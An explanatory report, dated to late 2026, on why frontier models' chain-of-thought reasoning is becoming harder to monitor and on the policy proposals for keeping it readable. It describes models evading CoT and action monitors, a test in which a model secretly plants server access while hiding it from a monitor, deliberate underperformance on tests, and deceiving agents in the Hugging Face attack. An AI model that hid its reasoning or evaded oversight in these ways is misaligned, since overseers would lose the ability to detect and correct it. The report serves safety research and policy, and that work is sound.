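Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to greater intelligence. If he is right, every company that builds a more capable model will face the same problem, whereas companies could address a decline caused by particular training methods or designs.

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues examined four factors that might affect the two indirect measures. Инк, a Russian business site, says the study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study supports the first two columns of the table, and the third is an inference from how companies build models.

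| Influence | Measure it can raise | What a company would lose by avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | No-CoT capability | Ability at almost every task |
| Some architectural changes | No-CoT capability | Savings in memory or training compute |
| Reinforcement learning | CoT controllability | Much of the model's skill at reasoning |
| Data written by other models | CoT controllability | A cheap supply of training text |

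Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Pachocki and colleagues judged its quality by perplexity, which comes from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that a model gives to the actual tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity did more silent problem-solving, probably because people skip steps when they write, and a model has to work out those steps internally to predict the text well.

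That part of the decline is mostly a by-product of capability. No company sets out to make its model think silently, but all of them want better predictions, and buyers would notice if a company stopped improving them. The company still chooses how large a model to run, though, and OpenAI's earlier experiments suggest that a smaller model with a longer trace can sometimes do as well and be easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. Инк lists saving computing power among the reasons for the decline. OpenAI's summary of the November study doesn't list it as a separate influence, perhaps because cost affects monitorability through other choices, such as model size and architecture.

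Architecture is more clearly a choice, but it is uncertain whether it contributed much to Astra's horizon. The increase from 6 minutes to 40 is nearly sevenfold, and the rough relationship from open models mentioned earlier would give about a sixfold increase for a doubling of depth, though the similarity may be a coincidence. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not its immediate predecessors', and "within a factor of two" could mean no increase. Still, the jump is too large to be the usual yearly trend, so either Astra's pretraining was an unusually big step, something else changed, or contamination made the estimate too high.

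Greater intelligence is a weaker explanation for controllability. In the March study, larger open models had more control over their traces, but the effect tapered off, so size alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 16.1% to 60.9%. The November study points to reinforcement learning and to training on text that other models wrote. A company could in principle change these training decisions and keep the same network.

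The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March finding that such training reduced control. The small Olmo model was trained only on mathematics, where the wording of the trace doesn't matter. Commercial models also train on many other tasks, many of which reward following instructions closely, and this habit might carry over from their answers to their traces. Because customers want models that do as they ask, this would be an unintended effect of commercial pressure on the trace. This explanation is a guess, but it would allow both studies to be right.

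Model-generated text might be the easiest influence to reduce. Redwood Research had already suggested that new models pick up bad habits from older models' output. A model trained on traces that an earlier model kept short or tidy may learn to write the same way, even though no grader rewarded it. Avoiding such text would cost money, but a developer would not have to give up a stronger network or most of its reinforcement learning.

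We can't turn these findings into percentages of the overall decline, because Pachocki and colleagues studied indirect measures. According to Инк, models with more control over their traces weren't always better at evading monitors. Most plausibly, the ability to solve problems silently grows largely as models become more capable, while control over the trace depends more on how companies train them. A company that sees the whole decline as an inevitable result of greater capability has less reason to look for the part it could avoid.

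## Proposals to keep reasoning readable, and who would bear the cost

A developer could slow the decline in monitorability by changing how it designs and trains its models, but it would have to pay for the changes even if its rivals did not make them. Every proposal for keeping reasoning readable has this problem.

### Why a developer may not act alone

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, are each planning a new model. Each can keep its model's reasoning readable, or choose a design and training method that make the model cheaper or more capable but hide its reasoning. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

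| | B stays readable | B goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes opaque | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B keeps its reasoning readable, developer A earns 4 by going opaque and 3 by staying readable. If B goes opaque, A earns 2 by going opaque too and 1 by staying readable. A gains 1 from opacity either way, and so does B, so both go opaque and earn 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would earn if both stayed readable. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Developers no longer gain from opacity if it brings them losses of more than 1, through a penalty or through their own incidents, delays and lost customers.

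Developers face few large penalties today for building models whose reasoning can't be read. Current rules mostly require them to report on their models, so a developer can file its reports and still build such a model. Customers exert almost no pressure either, because they can't read the reasoning traces and would struggle to notice what had disappeared from them.

A serious incident would hurt the developer, but much of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose switching to opaque reasoning raises the chance of such an incident by five percentage points, and the developer would lose 10 and the victims 20. The developer's expected loss is 0.5, too little to change its decision, while the expected loss to everyone is 1.5. The Hugging Face attack gives developers little reason to fear opacity in particular, because the agents described their deceptions openly in traces that nobody was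 reading at the time.

Delay is probably the largest burden at present, but it falls only on developers that won't proceed without working monitors. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he expected AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". A less careful rival would avoid both the delay and the expense of keeping reasoning readable.

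Developers release models repeatedly, so they can also respond to one another. Suppose A secretly makes its models' reasoning opaque and B does the same as soon as it finds out. If B finds out after one generation, A gains 1 in that generation and loses 1 in each later one, so by the third it is worse off than if both had stayed readable. If B takes three generations to find out, A breaks even in the sixth and falls behind in the seventh. Faster detection therefore makes cheating less attractive, even without a fine.

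If developers keep their models' reasoning readable only because they believe others do, a false report that a competitor has stopped can do as much damage as a true one. According to The Next Web, Pachocki answered the rumours about Astra's architecture because he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" that confused reporting might start.

### Publishing results and acting on them

In their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability and to publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards. They also asked developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. Pachocki and researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon were co-authors, so the request had supporters inside most of the companies that would have to carry it out.

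OpenAI has published the most. It has reported a controllability score since GPT-5.4, and in April 2026 Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets in its monitorability tests, with the code that computes the score. Anyone can now run those tests on an open model. Testing a commercial model requires its raw traces, so outsiders without them have to trust the developer or an auditor.

The tests probably cost little compared with training a model, but a developer risks its reputation by publishing the results. OpenAI gave its critics detailed evidence that Astra was hard to monitor. A company that discloses only that its model has become harder to monitor gives them much less to criticise. If every developer had to run the same tests, a company would no longer be at a disadvantage for being open about its results.

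It is harder to check whether a developer acts on the results. OpenAI released Astra despite its lower monitorability, and outsiders can't tell how much that finding counted in the decision. As a partial remedy, Redwood Research recommends in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that each company publish a policy on which designs could hide more reasoning, what evidence would clear such a design, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Outsiders could then compare the company's decisions with its own policy.

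Redwood also proposes that outside experts see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public, perhaps every six months. The reviews would cover both internal prototypes and released models that were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood's reason for including prototypes is that a company can abandon a design more cheaply early in its research.

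In one experiment Redwood suggests, testers give a model an ordinary main task and a harmful side task, such as repairing the shop's invoice code while secretly adding a way into its servers. They first tell the model to do both without alerting a CoT monitor, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to hide the side task better. The more often the model succeeds, the less monitorable it is. The fine-tuning guards against a model that deliberately does badly on the test.

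This scheme would require companies to reveal some intellectual property. Redwood argues that the public interest justifies this, but the companies would bear the loss, and their rivals might benefit from what they revealed.

### Paying for readable traces

The most direct way to keep reasoning readable is to run a smaller model that reasons at length, as OpenAI has suggested, and accept the added cost, known as the "monitorability tax". Customers would probably pay part of that cost through higher prices and wait longer for answers.

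Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a developer was paying the tax, because they can count the tokens a model uses but don't know which other models the developer could have offered. If one developer pays the tax and its rival doesn't, the one that pays also gets the payoff of 1 in the table. It could reduce that disadvantage by using the smaller model only where a hidden plan would do the most harm, such as for agents that can change the developer's security systems.

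A further stage of training might restore some readability with fewer resources. Anwar and colleagues repaired shortened traces with a reward that needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour and no monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for looking innocent to a monitor.

As with the shortened traces, the method improved monitorability in a model that had learned to evade a monitor and in one that had learned from artificial documents to be less open in its reasoning. Applying the same training to models without these problems made it easier for monitors and activation probes to predict unsafe responses.

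These results weaken the argument that lost readability can never be recovered, but the model with the shortened traces, gpt-oss-120b, is far weaker than Astra. A trace can also predict an answer well without revealing the motive behind it. In the invoice case, "Hard-code both" would predict the edit but leave out "That isn't really a fix."

### Limiting latent reasoning

A limit on latent reasoning would forbid some designs even if they saved money. The Frontier Model Forum proposed a mild version in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026). It advised developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until developers can learn as much from a network's internals as from its written reasoning. The advice applies only "all else equal", so it does not cover the difficult case where an opaque design is cheaper or better.

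Developers could write a stricter rule using opaque serial depth, a measure of how long a model can compute without writing text. Redwood suggests that auditors could verify a company's figure without seeing the model's design, by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false statements. It proposes that companies report depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with public weights. Outsiders can't work out Astra's depth from Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design.

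Depth is an imperfect basis for a ban. Redwood Research found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, had a high depth because of operations that take many steps but very little computation, and considers this a flaw in its own definition. A strict limit might penalise a harmless design while missing risky ones. For example, the measure can fail to show that agents with a lot of hidden reasoning have switched from text messages to exchanging activations. A shallow model might also learn bad behaviour by training on the output of a deep one.

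The alternative is to limit what a model can do undetected, whatever its design. In the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one contributor proposes that companies use a model internally only if it fails in tests to carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught, even when testers try hard to help it. The company could monitor these tests with any method it uses in practice, including reading the model's activations. If the model evaded detection, the company could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to read.

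This avoids favouring text over a better method. It also covers models that become opaque through ordinary training, which a depth limit would miss. But the proposer admits that it is hard to say how much help testers should give the model. Training directly against the monitor could make almost any model fail, while a simple prompt might miss abilities that the model could learn in normal training.

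Another contributor objects that the decision would come too late, because by the time the company tests the model, it has paid for training and its staff want to use the result. This would give them strong reasons to accept a weak test or a superficial repair, and the same dispute would recur with every model. The tests would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers had thought of, whereas a readable trace can reveal others.

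The damage from a new design might also appear too slowly for anyone to stop it in time. Suppose two designs can both silently solve problems of up to ten minutes, and that this limit doubles every year with the old design and every eight months with the new one. After a year the limits are 20 and about 28 minutes, a difference that the uncertainty in current measurements could easily hide. After two years they are 40 and 80 minutes, but by then the company may have built its products and training methods around the new design.

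The original proposer replies that evidence of harm makes it easier to persuade a company to drop a design. That is true, but the evidence comes after most of the money has been spent. Combining a depth limit with a sabotage test would help. The limit would rule out the most extreme designs before training, and the test could catch other losses of monitorability afterwards. Developers could at first commit only to publishing the test results, which would give them less reason to manipulate the tests than if they had to reach a pass mark.

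### Talks between companies and the three dismissals

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on AI safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI researcher and one of the two lead authors on the 2025 monitorability paper, was doing "cross-company work" on commitments to preserve monitoring. Balesni publicly called a proposal to avoid neuralese one of the industry's top priorities for lowering the risk from AI.

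Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak (the paper's other lead author) and their colleague Jasmine Wang. The three give different accounts of what the company told them, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI also implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

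Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They urged the company to honour its promise to host outside auditors, keep its most advanced models monitorable, let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations, and set clear rules for such contacts. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three denied being the source of The Information's report on Astra's architecture. Korbak wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents'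 thinking.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also alleged a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, in a statement published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, and agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI".

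Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to give details about former employees, but it has left the researchers' account largely unanswered. The dispute matters for the proposals because Redwood's way of checking depth relies on interviews and on staff reporting false claims. If employees fear that talking to an auditor could get them fired, that check won't work well, whatever the true reason for these dismissals.

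### A common limit based on perplexity

OpenAI agreed that the industry needs a commitment but didn't say what it should be. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they reach a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to CoT monitors.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements on text from its internal code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the logarithm of the perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to resolve open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, equivalent to choosing the next token from that many equally likely options. OpenAI expects another large jump in ability when the logarithm falls to between 0.68 and 0.70.

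Models that predict text better can also do more reasoning silently. A perplexity limit would address this cause of the decline, which a depth limit would largely miss. The table compares how the two limits would apply to four causes, as inferred from what each limit measures.

| Cause of lower monitorability | Limit on depth | Limit on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| More loops, or latent vectors in place of text | Applies | Applies only if the model predicts text better |
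| Better pretraining with the same design | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| A length penalty | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Later training on text from other models | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Pachocki acknowledges that companies test on different text and that reasoning training makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much stronger model. Nobody has said who would verify the scores, and Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

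The limit would disadvantage the leading developer most, since that developer would reach it first and have to wait while others caught up. OpenAI accepted a smaller disadvantage by publishing scores that help its rivals judge its progress. Sam Altman, its chief executive, backed the proposal, but neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing.

### Safety cases that depend on monitoring

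A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI set out its approach to safety cases for training, and Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a "core pillar" of them. A safety case limits what a developer does only if the developer stops or restricts the model when it can't show that its monitors work.

Apollo Research has agreed to examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training didn't encourage them to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Much of the support for the first three claims depends on the fourth. Suppose a monitor finds no attempts in 10,000 randomly chosen sessions. If it catches every attempt, the true share of sessions with an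 attempt is below 0.03%, at 95% confidence. If it catches only one in five, the share could be as high as 0.15%.

An outside reviewer can test the detection claim by planting sabotage in some sessions and measuring how much of it the monitors catch. The result will be too optimistic if real sabotage is harder to spot than the planted kind. The developer pays for the tests, and for any delay if the monitors fail them.

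Pachocki wants to go further than voluntary safety cases. In *An Alien Mind*, he called for "widely mandated safety bars" on continued development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared standards existed. A mandatory standard would solve the problem of the two developers by applying to both, but he didn't say what level of monitorability it should require.

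### Confidential access for auditors

Auditors can read raw traces under a confidentiality agreement without exposing them to rivals. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hid o1's trace mainly to protect it from pressure in training, and secondarily to prevent distillation. Neither is a strong reason to withhold traces from an auditor.

Companies still worry about leaks. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what auditors could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators placed inside one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for the few organisations able to do such evaluations to compare companies.

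On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had about as much access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. The agreement excludes model architecture, so METR couldn't use this access to check whether Anthropic was complying with a depth limit.

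OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one of them on whether monitors can detect subversion. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' activations.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic in giving evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements are still the most concrete step OpenAI has taken since the letter, because outsiders will be able to examine whether its monitors work.

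### What the law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. According to The Next Web, the report must cover evaluations, safety measures and reports from outside evaluators, and include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. OpenAI has signed the full code.

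The samples let someone outside the company check part of its work, but they would reveal little about monitorability if they contained only questions and answers, without the reasoning traces. The reporting duty also doesn't require a developer to keep its traces readable, so a company could report a steep decline in monitorability and still comply.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closest in the United States to a legal duty on monitoring. As enacted, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the state. These include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that couldn't read its model's reasoning might miss such an incident, but the law doesn't require it to preserve readable traces.

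Six American companies also signed a White House accord on 29 September, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. None of these rules penalises opacity enough to outweigh what a developer gains from it. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A legislature that agreed could penalise opacity, but it would first need to define readable reasoning in terms a court could apply.

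### The case against fighting for readable text

Models' reasoning may become less readable as they grow more capable, regardless of what developers agree to. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki attributes the decline in readability partly to better pretraining and to models' growing control over their reasoning traces. He adds that agents increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other agents, and that the company has to supervise many of those interactions. A ban on looping would not solve any of these three problems.

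This is a good reason not to rely on a ban alone, but it doesn't justify giving up readable reasoning early. Extra time is valuable if researchers can use it to develop other ways of monitoring. Pachocki himself says the problems may be solvable, and experiments by Anwar and colleagues show that training can restore some of what a model has lost.

A ban could also reward developers who ignore it. If A complies and B doesn't, B gets 4 and A gets 1. The most widely used opaque model might then come from the less careful company. Pachocki sees a related danger in slowing down, because people will need powerful AI to defend computer systems against other AI. American competition law could complicate an agreement between rivals to hold back a technology.

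Breaking a ban seems to bring little advantage at present, because looping has so far brought only modest savings. Members of an agreement would therefore give up less now than they might after someone finds a way to make long latent reasoning work. The agreement would still need to cover the strongest developers and include a way to detect cheating quickly. Without those conditions, a ban would mostly restrain the companies that least need it, as critics argue.

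Other kinds of monitoring might eventually make readable traces unnecessary. OpenAI already uses activation probes on all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and on internal use of its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the probes supplement a model that reads the traces rather than replacing it.

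A probe looks for patterns its developers trained it to recognise, whereas a sentence in a trace can reveal a plan nobody expected. Researchers are trying to get similar explanations from activations. One method, the natural language autoencoder, trains a model to describe activations in words. Redwood doesn't count these descriptions as readable reasoning when training has strongly rewarded them for carrying information about the activations, because the words may stop meaning what people think they mean. OpenAI is also working on monitors with direct access to a network's internals, which Pachocki describes as a direction the company is pursuing, not as a finished replacement.

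Monitoring actions is more mature, since tool calls are easy to record and a reviewer can block a dangerous one before it runs. But UK AISI's escape tests showed that a capable model can often get past this monitoring in a weak sandbox. Redwood adds that an agent that can reason at length unmonitored could work out less conspicuous ways to act. Losing the reasoning trace would therefore also make it harder to catch the agent by watching its actions.
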